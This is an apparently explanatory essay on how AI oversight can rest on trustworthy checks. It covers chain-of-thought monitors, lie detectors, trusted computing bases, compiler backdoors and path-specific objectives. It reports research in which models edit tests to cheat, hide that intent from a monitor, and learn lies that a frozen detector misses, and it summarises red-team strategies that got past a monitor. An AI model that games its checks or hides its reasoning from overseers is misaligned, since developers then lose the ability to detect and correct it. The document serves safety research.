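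An auditor also needs to be tested again whenever it changes. Anthropic's first monitor for staff use of Mythos Preview inside the company gave its verdict immediately, and Anthropic later switched to one that reasons first. A staff member at METR, an independent assessor, spent three weeks looking for ways past this monitoring. Of ten strategies that took moderate effort, five largely failed against the first version and seven and a half against the second. Yet on seven real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour, the first version caught six and the second caught five. A difference of one transcript is too small to show a decline, but it does show why results for one version can't be assumed to hold for the next. The best strategy got past both versions almost every time. Anthropic also regularly updates the filters that determine which alarms reach a person, without measuring how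 each update affects detection.

### OpenAI's test of a fixed monitor

The clearest demonstration of what a fixed auditor can and cannot do is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues that preceded the work on spillover. The researchers used GPT-4o, a general language model, to watch a much more capable reasoning model during its training. They gave GPT-4o written instructions to look for cheating and never updated it.

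The reasoning model had to change a codebase so that a set of tests would pass. It discovered two tricks that passed the tests on nearly every task without the required programming. Once the researchers knew about the tricks, they could find them in the training records with a simple text search, which they used to measure how many cases the monitor had caught.

| What the monitor could see | First trick | Second trick | Both |
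|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

A weaker model could therefore monitor a stronger one well, as long as it could read the stronger one's reasoning. The researchers used a hand-written rule to confirm the monitor's accuracy, but the rule covered only known tricks. They knew of few hacks in these programming tasks that the monitor had missed, though they had not searched systematically.

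In a second experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model on tasks that made cheating easy. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals. GPT-4o now saw only the chain of thought. While its verdict was not part of the reward, its detection rate rose during training until it caught almost every cheat. The rate rose because the model began to state more openly that it intended to cheat, not because the monitor had improved.

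The researchers then changed the reward so that the model had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. This model solved more tasks honestly than the first and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. The researchers could see this because they had a separate measure of cheating. To a developer who had only the monitor, the model would have seemed to have stopped cheating.

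The same monitor worked better as a filter. The researchers let each model try a task up to 32 times and accepted the first solution that passed the monitor. Early in training, the model rewarded for passing the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the other model, without more accepted cheats. From about a quarter of the way through, accepted cheats rose quickly for that model and stayed rare for the other. However, midway through training the other model often used all 32 attempts without finding an acceptable solution, though developers can at least see that failure.

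Josh Levy, in a comment discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, objected that the experiment made concealment easy. The monitor could not see the model's actions, so the model only had to keep its plan out of its reasoning. If the monitor had seen both, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheat in both. Baker and colleagues accept that such simple cheats could go unnoticed only because of this restriction, which they imposed to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning.

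OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised developers against applying strong pressure directly to the chain of thought, and urged extreme caution even with light pressure, because it is hard to tell when a model starts hiding its intentions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since similarly recommended that developers, other things being equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

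### What have researchers found since?

Some later results suggest that the problem is wider. One finding is that penalties on outputs can spill over into the reasoning. Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues also report, in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, that concealment learned under a monitor can carry over to tasks not included in training.

Others suggest that the outcome depends on the auditor and on the rest of the reward. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to insert hidden flaws into code while avoiding monitors. The model learned to use its reasoning to succeed more often when it faced either a monitor that saw only the finished code or one that read the reasoning. When it faced both at once, it could not do so without alerting the one that read the reasoning. This suggests that two auditors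 with different blind spots can be much harder to deceive than either alone.

The same review describes how Kaufmann and colleagues propose to predict when pressure on the reasoning does damage. They divide the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the chain of thought. If the output part encourages something that the chain-of-thought part penalises the model for writing about, the two conflict and monitorability falls. OpenAI's second experiment fits this description, because cheating could earn the reward for passing the tests, while the monitor penalised writing about it. Kaufmann and colleagues predict no such harm if the two parts are unrelated, and an improvement in monitorability if they favour the same thing.

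Monitors can also get better without retraining. In its December 2025 tests, OpenAI found that reasoning models were better monitors when they had more time to reason, and that the extra time helped more when they could read the chain of thought. A developer could therefore strengthen a frozen auditor by giving it more computing time, but would then have to test it again at the new setting.

### When does a lie detector produce honesty?

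In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied what determines whether training with a fixed detector works. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer, and an answer that contradicts the facts. They used 5% of the examples to fit a lie detector, a simple statistical classifier applied to a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Then they froze the detector and used it to help label the rest.

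The labelling simulated a company with cheap reviewers who like a pleasing lie and expensive reviewers who check the answers the detector flags. A truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1. The simulated reviewers chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, but their formula yields 12%.) A model therefore did best by lying without being detected.

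Two training methods gave very different results. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their rewards, so it can explore. The rewards come from a second model trained on the reviewers' choices. In DPO, the model learns only from pairs of answers already in the dataset.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
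|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the models lied in the great majority of answers once the detection rate fell below about 70%. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a random lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if t is below one third. Models that lied at much higher detection rates must therefore have learned which lies the detector would miss, and they did evade it with very high probability. Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates.

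The models evaded the detector even though it was fixed in an unusually strict way. It read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training, so the trained model could evade it only through its choice of words, not by changing its own internal activity. The detector's verdict reached the trained model only indirectly, through the reviewers' choices and the reward model. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model that had learned from the true rewards, lying generally increased at a given detection rate.

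GRPO also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, in this case an honest one. If β is the strength of the penalty and training reaches its optimum, the odds of an undetected lie against the truth are

odds after training = odds in the reference model × e^(1/β),

because the lie earns 1 more than the truth. Suppose the reference model produces an undetectable lie once in 10,000 answers and otherwise tells the truth. With β = 0.2, the multiplier is 148 and the trained model lies in about 1.5% of its answers. With β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000 and the share is 69%, and with β = 0.05 the model lies nearly all the time. Real training doesn't reach the optimum, and a reward model won't reproduce the rewards exactly, but the experiment showed a similar pattern. At a detection rate of about 70%, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying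 fell towards zero as β rose. At about 90% detection, β mattered much less.

The detection rate depends partly on how many false alarms are acceptable. When Cundy and Gleave set the detector to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of truthful answers, it caught about 68% of lies, and at 1% it caught about 91%. A company that reduced false alarms to save its expensive reviewers' time could therefore turn an honest model into an evasive one. However, many of the undetected lies still scored much higher on the detector than truthful answers did, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

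These results come from one dataset, simulated reviewers, and models of at most eight billion parameters that had already been trained to be honest. Larger models make better detectors possible, but a larger reward model may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use weak penalties for moving away from the reference model, so one of the main protections may be missing from the models that most need it. A later study from the same organisation, FAR.AI, used a coding task in which models learned to cheat on their own. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, some models changed their activations and others learned to justify the cheating, but strong penalties for triggering the detector and for moving away from the reference model produced honest models.

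### Does the brain have a fixed check inside the loop?

The blogger thezvi made the best-known case against all such training in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), arguing that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the technique they use to find out what the model is doing, because training on that technique teaches the model to defeat it. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes (2026) agrees with this rule for straightforward training of language models. But he thinks that the human brain does what the rule forbids and partly avoids the harm.

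His example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Some innate part of the brain must therefore turn a learned belief into a reward or punishment. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises his wider view that the brain has a learning subsystem, which starts out much like an untrained neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which gives the learning subsystem its goals and rewards.

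If a language model received a penalty whenever it represented a friend as suffering, training could change the representation. Byrnes argues that the brain mostly avoids this because it stores beliefs and desires in different places, updating beliefs to predict the world better and desires in response to reward. The reward signal doesn't directly alter the beliefs that the innate circuit reads, so "The loop doesn't close." A person who dislikes the thought of a friend's suffering may want to help, but the dislike doesn't directly remove the belief that the friend is suffering. On this account, the separate updating protects the circuit, and a hardwired circuit that read beliefs open to change by reward would be as easy to defeat as OpenAI's monitor.

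Byrnes soon qualified the argument. Suppose a system can already think of two deceptive plans, one that sets off a detector and one that doesn't. Rewards won't directly create the second plan, but they will make it more common if the system happens to try it. The system may also approach such a plan in small steps, each a little better rewarded than the last.

One reader suggested that the brain's check is robust because an accurate model of other people is useful for many other things. Byrnes replied that this usefulness protects the model but not the check. People can learn to avoid triggering an unpleasant social reaction while still fully understanding the situation, and he thinks this happens often. Another reader doubted that the brain has any such mechanism for something as complicated as caring about other people's states of mind. A third proposed applying the detector's rewards only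 to the weights that hold an AI system's desires, but acknowledged that such weights may not exist.

Byrnes is also sceptical of the simplest fixed check, an unchanging judge that rates a system that keeps learning. In an exchange quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he argues that under strong training the system will find ways to fool the judge, and that weak training will eventually fail to correct the system's drift from its original good behaviour. The review replies that regular correction from several different judges might keep the drift within bounds.

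Developers who insist on training against a check have a more practical reason to keep it fixed. Neel Nanda, who studies model internals, thinks that if a model trains against a frozen detector, developers can probably still fit a new one afterwards and use it for evaluation. If they refit the detector every hundred steps, training rewards the model for abandoning any internal pattern that a detector of that type could read. Refitting would probably suppress the unwanted behaviour better, but it could leave nothing for a later auditor to find. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, has already used a detector of false statements both to steer a model in use and to supply part of its reward in training, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

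### When can the chain stop at a fixed auditor?

A fixed program can search each grader's input for the model's chain of thought and halt the training run if it finds any. An engineer can read the whole rule. The model gets no reward for passing the check and normally has no control over what the grader's software receives. Engineers can test whether the program works by planting leaks, and the result will hold until somebody changes the rule or the data format. The program therefore needs a careful examination, repeated after each such change, but no standing monitor of its own.

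A language model that looks for cheating can end the chain of monitors only under stricter conditions. Developers have to keep its verdicts out of the reward and limit the other decisions that depend on them. Someone has to test the exact version in use on cheats found without its help, and repeat the test as the monitored system changes, because the model's detection rate depends on what that system does. This takes continuing work but doesn't require more monitors.

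Developers who put a fixed auditor into the reward need a second one outside it. Cundy and Gleave recommend this, and also recommend a detection rate above 90%, little exploration, and keeping the model close to an honest reference model. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* instead proposes evaluating the version of the model from before such training, and doing no further capabilities training afterwards. A second auditor adds a link to the chain, which can end there if the two auditors have different blind spots, if nobody starts training against the second, and if the developers can tolerate the damage from whatever both miss.

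## Can a small trusted computing base end the chain?

A short program that searches a grader's input doesn't need a standing monitor, because an engineer can read the whole program. Computer security researchers reached much the same idea in the early 1970s, when they faced their own regress. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The operating system, the program that controls the machine, was supposed to keep their files apart, but it could fail, and so could any program that watched it.

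Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* why nobody could vouch for the security of the operating systems of the time. They contained 100,000 instructions or more, and nearly all of this code had unrestricted access to the machine. A hostile user who could write programs could take control by exploiting a single mistake anywhere in it. The hardware could check which parts of memory a program used, but operating systems mostly ran with the check suspended or set to allow everything.

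Anderson proposed moving the important decisions into one small mechanism, which would compare every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what the user was allowed to do. He called the concept a reference monitor. Despite its name it works as a firewall, since it blocks forbidden access instead of reporting it afterwards. Any implementation has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
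- It always runs, even when the operating system itself asks for access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

These requirements replace an endless series of monitors with a finite inspection. If nobody can alter the mechanism, an inspection of it stays valid. If no program can bypass it, one inspection covers every program on the machine. If it is small, somebody can finish the inspection. Anderson equated this last requirement with being provable.

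The Orange Book, a Department of Defense (1985) standard, defined a trusted computing base (TCB) as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, that enforce its security policy. Under this definition a TCB can be large. It may include the whole operating system, and it usually covers much of the system if the designers added security as an afterthought. The standard put such systems in its lower classes because confidence in them had to come from tests, and no test of anything so complex can be exhaustive. In the best systems, most components could be completely untrusted.

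By the same definition, a TCB also depends on administrators to enter the right information, such as each user's clearance, and inspecting the code won't reveal their mistakes. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) described the standard as only an interim stage because of shortcomings that specialists had debated for years, but the idea of a small core that people can verify outlasted the standard.

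### What does a proof about a small kernel establish?

seL4 is the best-known attempt to meet the third requirement in full. It is a microkernel, the core of an operating system reduced to the functions that need full control of the hardware. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that it has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system. At the usual rate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, the larger systems must contain thousands of bugs.

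The developers proved that, for every possible input, seL4's code does what its specification says. Klein, Andronick and colleagues show in *seL4* why testing could not have established this, using a tiny program that divides the smaller of two numbers by the larger. Two tests, one with 4 and 2 and the other with 8 and 16, together run every line and find no error, but the program divides by zero when given 0 and −1.

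The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The first states what the kernel should do, the second states how, and the third is the C code. The scheduler, for example, decides which program the processor runs next. The first description lets it pick any program that is ready to run. The second makes it search a set of queues in order of priority, and the C code builds those queues in memory.

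To link two descriptions, the developers defined a relation R that says which abstract state, σ, each concrete state, s, can stand for. They then proved that

if R(s, σ) holds and the code can move from s to s′, the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

So if the two match at the start, they match after every step for as long as the kernel runs. Programs running on top of it cannot break the match, because the proof covers anything they might do, including attacks.

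The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 200,000 lines. The work took about 20 person-years including research and tools, 11 of them specific to seL4. While linking the code to the second description, the developers found 160 bugs in the C, only 16 of which had also turned up through testing, early use or automatic analysis. The full set of proofs now exceeds a million lines and includes proofs that the kernel can stop applications from altering one another's data or learning one another's secrets without permission. Heiser listed the secrecy proof for 64-bit Arm processors as unfinished in March 2026, but the seL4 project has since announced that it is complete.

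A small trusted computing base matters because, as Heiser explains, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as large would take about 100 times the work, or 1,100 person-years at the original rate. Splitting it into ten independent modules could in theory reduce that to 110 person-years, though Heiser considers this highly optimistic.

A proof also covers only the version of the kernel that was checked, so changes require further proof. One new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions on which much of the proof relied, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

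The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, small defects turned up in every class of code that the proof doesn't cover. The table lists the proof's main assumptions, most of them from seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| What the proof relies on | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
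| About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code | Ordinary programming mistakes |
| The processor and memory | Design faults, tampering or stray radiation |
| Devices that access memory directly | A faulty driver could let a device overwrite the kernel |
| The model of how information can travel | Secrets could leak through the timing of events |
| The specification | It may leave out something that users expect |

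The compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor, was originally on this list. In some configurations an automatic tool now proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The verification still covers only kernels that run on a single processor core.

Heiser concludes that verification takes the kernel out of the TCB, because a kernel that has been proved correct no longer has to be trusted. The Orange Book's definition still includes it, since the system would be insecure if the kernel failed. The two conclusions reflect the difference between functional and evidential need. Security still depends on the kernel, but belief in the kernel now rests on a proof and a short list of assumptions.

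### Who checks the proof?

The 200,000-line proof also needs checking, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The developers used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small component checks each step. A mistake in the rest of the program can waste a user's time but cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. So even an unreliable person or program can search for the proof without a monitor.

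Klein and colleagues admit that the checking component could have a bug, but they consider one that affects their result extremely unlikely. Anyone worried about this could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines, and Isabelle can already pass its proofs to a separate small checking tool. A faulty proof would then be accepted only if an attack or accident made both short programs fail in the same way.

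Independent checkers have the same limits as the missile programs that students wrote separately. The people who wrote them may misunderstand the same rule of logic. Both checkers will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and both assume that the rules of logic are consistent, which raises the separate problem of whether a system can prove its own soundness. seL4's developers advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry first about its assumptions about hardware and low-level code, because those are much more likely to cause trouble.

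The last step, from C to the processor's instructions, has weaker support because it uses several automatic tools, two of which offer less assurance than Isabelle. A claim about the running kernel is therefore only as well supported as the weakest step it depends on.

### What if the compiler is lying?

An engineer who reads a firewall's source code normally assumes that the computer runs what the source describes. Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed how that assumption can fail. He targeted the C compiler, which was itself written in C, so people used the existing compiler to produce each new version.

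Thompson first changed the compiler to recognise the source of the login program and add a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes again. Once he had compiled and installed this version, he could delete both changes from the source. Anyone who read the clean source and compiled it with the installed compiler would still get a corrupt compiler.

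Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He could also have attacked an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, where a flaw is harder to find. His argument resembles premise 3 of the audit-regress argument, because anyone who relies on inspecting source code also relies on every tool between that source and the machine. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) recounts that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never found out. He had also corrupted the disassembler, the tool they would have used to examine the compiled program.

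Several obvious remedies only move the problem. Users could compile everything themselves, but their compiler may already be corrupt. They could write programs in an interpreted language, but the interpreter also has to exist as machine code. They could let one trusted organisation build all the software, but that organisation would then be the best target for an attack.

Wheeler developed a better test from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Call the suspect compiler A and its published source s, and let T be a different compiler. Write c(s, X) for the result of compiling s with X. The test has two stages:

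1. Compile s with T, which gives a new compiler, B = c(s, T).
2. Compile s with B, and compare the result with A, bit by bit.

The first stage produces B, which looks nothing like A because T generates machine code in its own way. For example, T may put temporary values in the last free slot where A uses the first. But B behaves as s specifies, so the machine code it produces will use the first slot. If A is faithful to s, c(s, B) should therefore equal A exactly. If A contains Thompson's changes, c(s, B) will lack them and the comparison will fail, unless T added the same changes.

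Wheeler recommends first having A compile its own source to confirm that it reproduces itself. This self-check makes sure that the comparison is meaningful, but it can't show whether A has been tampered with. Thompson's compiler would pass because it was built to reproduce itself, and an untampered compiler that stamps its output with the time might fail.

The trusted compiler, T, does not have to be trustworthy in general. It may be slow or even malicious, as long as this doesn't affect the test result. Attackers choose their targets and may corrupt several popular compilers, so the chance that A and T share an attack can't be calculated simply by multiplying two small probabilities. A tester should therefore pick a T that the attacker is unlikely to have considered. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a formal proof of the method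 and demonstrates it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler used in industry.

The method shows only that a compiler matches its source. If someone hides an attack in the source and no reader notices it, the compiler will still pass.

Another answer is to build everything up from a seed, a program so small that a person can check its machine code directly. A 500-byte seed, written as 1,000 hexadecimal digits, would fit on a page. It might only turn typed digits into machine code. A programmer could use it to build a simple assembler, use that to build a simple compiler, and continue in stages up to a modern one. Every stage after the seed starts from source that people can read, so there is no inherited compiler that could contain a hidden attack. But somebody has to read and maintain all the intermediate programs. The seed also needs a processor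 and usually an operating system, either of which could be corrupt.

A corrupt compiler is much less likely than a mistake in ordinary reward code to expose a chain of thought to a grader that shouldn't see it. Such mistakes have already exposed reasoning at two companies. The risk from the compiler would grow if a company let a model it did not trust maintain its build tools.

### What would a trusted reward pipeline look like?

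Suppose a company has 500 training environments, each with its own program for collecting an episode and sending parts of it to a grader. Any of these programs could send the chain of thought by mistake, so all 500 belong to the trusted computing base. If each independently has a 1% chance of containing such a mistake, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

The company could instead have one component, an input builder, prepare everything any grader sees. One program is much easier to check than 500. If a day of careful review cuts a program's chance of a mistake from 1% to 0.1%, reviewing the input builder takes one day, while reviewing the separate programs takes 500. Without this review, centralising the work does not reduce the expected damage. If the input builder also has a 1% chance of a mistake that exposes every environment, the expected number of leaking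 environments is five under either design.

Anderson's three requirements translate fairly directly:

| Requirement | What it means for the input builder |
|---|---|
| Always invoked | Graders accept input from nowhere else, and environments have no way to contact them |
| Tamper-proof | Environment authors, training jobs and the model in training cannot change its code or settings |
| Small | It copies a short list of permitted fields and does little else |

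Copying only permitted fields is safer than searching for reasoning and deleting it. If engineers add a field or change the format of the transcript, a program that copies only the task, the answer and the test results will leave out the new material, while a program that deletes reasoning may fail to recognise it and let it through.

Copying the right fields doesn't help if an environment has already put reasoning into one of them. The server that runs the model should therefore separate the reasoning from the answer and actions before sending anything to an environment. It can keep the reasoning and give it back to the model on the next turn. Any code that can read the reasoning and also influence what reaches the grader belongs to the trusted base, even if it isn't labeled that way.

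The separation can be written as an equation. Let a(x) be the text that the input builder prepares from the permitted inputs, x. If v is the reasoning, a grader g gives the score

S(x, v) = g(a(x)).

Since v does not appear on the right, noninterference holds for any grader, even a language model that gives different marks to the same text, as long as v does not affect its random choices. Paired runs also become easier, because a tester can swap the reasoning and compare the two inputs that the builder prepares instead of the language model's marks, which vary by chance. The inputs should be identical character for character, so any difference reveals a leak.

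The equation assumes that the grader has no other source of information. A grader that can open files or run commands might find the full transcript on a shared disk, so an operating system has to isolate the grader. seL4's proofs cover this kind of separation.

Information can also travel by routes that nobody designed to carry it. The Orange Book calls these covert channels and divides them into storage and timing channels. For example, one program might signal to another by filling up a shared disk. In a reward pipeline, the time at which an answer arrives could show how long the model spent reasoning. If the arrival time distinguishes 100 lengths of reasoning, it reveals up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per episode. A grader that happened to give quick answers higher scores would then favour short reasoning, and short reasoning was the main reason GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.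 The input builder should leave out times, token counts and anything else that depends on the reasoning.

Under this design, environment authors lose the freedom to score whatever they like, and some will have good reasons to ask for exceptions. Each exception adds code or settings that somebody must check. An input builder is also easier to include from the start than to add later. Anderson expected that rebuilding existing operating systems to be secure would be neither economically nor technically feasible, and a company with hundreds of old environments might find that many of them depend on full access to the transcript.

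### Could labels follow the reasoning instead?

A single input builder is too restrictive if many programs have legitimate uses for the reasoning. The alternative is to track information as it moves. Every piece of data carries a label, and anything computed from it gets the same label. If a program summarises the chain of thought and saves the summary in a file called "notes", the file will carry the label "derived from reasoning" and the grader's software won't open it. A search for the original text would probably miss the summary.

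Strict tracking would block too much, because the model's answer also derives from its reasoning. The system therefore needs one approved point that removes the answer's label and lets it through. That point must distinguish answers from reasoning correctly, so it belongs to the trusted base, along with the software that attaches and checks the labels. The programs in between no longer need to be trusted.

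CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, apply information-flow tracking to AI agents, mainly to prevent prompt injection. In these attacks, a web page or email contains instructions that hijack the agent. A rule can, for instance, stop the agent from sending confidential files to an address that came from an untrusted email. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so it works even if the model follows the email's instructions. But a cautious rule will also block some harmless actions, such as replying to a new customer whose address appears only in an email. A reward pipeline would involve the same tradeoff between blocking useful data and approving more exceptions.

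### What does a trusted base leave unprotected?

A well-built input builder could end the chain of monitors for direct leaks, under the same conditions as the short program that searches a grader's input. The remaining assumptions would be about hardware, build tools and settings.

Even a perfect input builder would do nothing about spillover, which occurs when graders see only outputs. It also could not stop employees from reading the reasoning and choosing which model to release.

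The other gap is that the specification may restrict the wrong variable. Heiser points out that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. The specification of an input builder might bar the field named "reasoning" from reaching a grader. But a model might also do some of its planning in code comments or in messages to a copy of itself, which the grader is allowed to read. The input builder would meet its specification while passing those plans on, so a proof of its correctness would still be valid.

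## Can the structure of the objective make a monitor unnecessary?

An input builder controls what a grader reads, but a system can also raise its score by changing the world that the grader measures. Suppose a news recommender earns a reward for each click, and readers with extreme opinions click more. The recommender can raise its score by making its readers more extreme, even if no grader ever reads their opinions. Designers could build the objective so that changing readers' opinions would not raise the score. This would be a structural guarantee, which follows from a system's design under stated assumptions rather than from watching it run.

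### How does a diagram reveal an incentive?

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. Each point in a diagram is a variable, and an arrow from one point to another means the first directly affects the second. One point is the agent's decision and at least one is a utility, the quantity the agent maximises. In the news example, the decision is the choice of posts and the utility is clicks. Arrows run from the choice of posts to the reader's opinions, from the opinions to clicks, and directly from the choice of posts to clicks.

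An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. Everitt and colleagues prove that in a diagram with a single decision, this incentive is possible exactly when a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from the decision through the variable to a utility. The path from posts through opinions to clicks meets this condition. An earlier test that Everitt and colleagues published in 2019 required only that the agent would gain if it could set the variable, so it would also flag the reader's original opinions, which the program cannot change.

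The formal definition compares the agent's ordinary score with the score it would get if the variable had the value it would have taken under some other decision. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Posts shown | Reader's opinions | Clicks per post |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | As apolitical posts leave them | 0.5 |
| Political | As political posts leave them | 0.7 |
| Political | As apolitical posts leave them | 0.4 |

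The program does best by showing political posts, which earn 0.7. They would earn only 0.4 if they did not change readers' opinions. The other 0.3 comes from changing those opinions, so the program has a control incentive on them.

If the diagram has no path from the decision through the variable to the utility, the program has no incentive to change the variable. Either the decision does not affect the variable, so the variable would have had the same value under any decision, or the variable does not affect the utility, so its value makes no difference to the score. A path shows only that some set of numbers would create an incentive, and the real numbers may not. If the last row of the table also read 0.7, for example, the program would gain nothing by changing opinions. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is.

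### Why does cutting the path remove the incentive?

Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model of the reader's preferences and rewarding the program for the clicks this model predicts. If the model describes readers whose opinions the program has not changed, then changing their opinions no longer affects the reward. The reward is 0.4 for political posts and 0.5 for apolitical ones, so the program chooses apolitical posts.

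The program could still show political posts, and they would still change people's opinions, but it no longer has an incentive to change them. A ban on political posts would stop the posts without removing the incentive. If whoever wrote the ban had overlooked another way to make readers click more, the program would still gain from using it.

The preference model has to predict what the original reader would click on. If designers train it on readers whom earlier posts have influenced, its predictions will reflect that influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the reader saw only that post.

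### Path-specific objectives

In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues generalised this approach. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are delicate partly because it may be unethical for designers to rank them. The code that computes the reward can be delicate because an agent that alters it may also remove the penalty for altering it.

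Training scores each action as if the delicate state had followed its natural course, unaffected by that action. For a single step, let R(a, z) be the score for action a when the delicate state is z, and let z(a) be the state that follows from a. The two objectives are

ordinary: R(a, z(a))

path-specific: R(a, z(ā)),

where ā is a default action. Since z(ā) does not depend on a, the agent cannot raise its score by changing the delicate state.

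Designers can estimate the natural course of the state in three ways. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trustworthy default policy, which requires a good simulator. They can also use a rule for how the state usually develops, or assume that it doesn't change. If they instead use the state that the agent's own actions produce, they are back to ordinary reinforcement learning, and the unwanted incentive returns.

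Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. The standard agent pushes the person aside and takes the short way. The path-specific agent's score is calculated as if the person were still blocking the short way, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way.

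The agent can still observe the person and respond to where they are. If the person has already fallen into the river, the score is calculated as if they will stay there, and the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also considered an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then uses the open path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. The agent has no reason to push anyone into the river or to pull them out.

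A penalty of 11 for pushing the person would also work in this simple setting, because the standard agent's plan would then earn −1. But if a monitor catches a push only with probability t, the plan earns 10 − 11t on average, which beats the long way whenever t is below 9/11, or about 82%. The agent would then gain by making its pushes harder to detect. Under the path-specific objective, an undetected push earns nothing extra, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it.

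*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) tested both kinds of remedy in two simple games. One remedy removes the causal paths that make deception advantageous. The other detects unsafe policies and replaces them with a safe one, so it alone needs a way to recognise an unsafe policy.

### Does it work for recommendations?

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method in a simulated service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A population of small neural networks recommended articles and learned from the clicks. Every ten steps, a selection procedure replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the kinds of article they saw.

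Selecting recommenders by clicks favours those whose users have become predictable, even if no recommender aimed to make them so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculated the selection score as if users' preferences had followed their natural course. They treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because building loyalty through good service is acceptable.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, preferences drifted more slowly under all three estimates of the natural course than under ordinary selection. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

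But users' preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly. An earlier method, which moved recommenders to different users at every step, slowed the drift at first by slowing learning. But it later made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting further.

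Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. The simulated users' preferences were not stable.

### Earlier designs that cut the same path

Several earlier proposals also replace the delicate state with a value that the agent's action does not affect.

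| Design | What the agent should not influence | What the score uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | A person's preferences | A model of the preferences fixed in advance |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces the reward | Feedback on an action other than the one the agent took |
| Counterfactual rewards | The reward function | The reward function that a default policy would have led to |

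In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action, and the supervisor rates a second action drawn independently from the same policy. If the first action is a bribe, it may raise the rating, but the credit goes to the second action. Training therefore doesn't systematically favour bribes.

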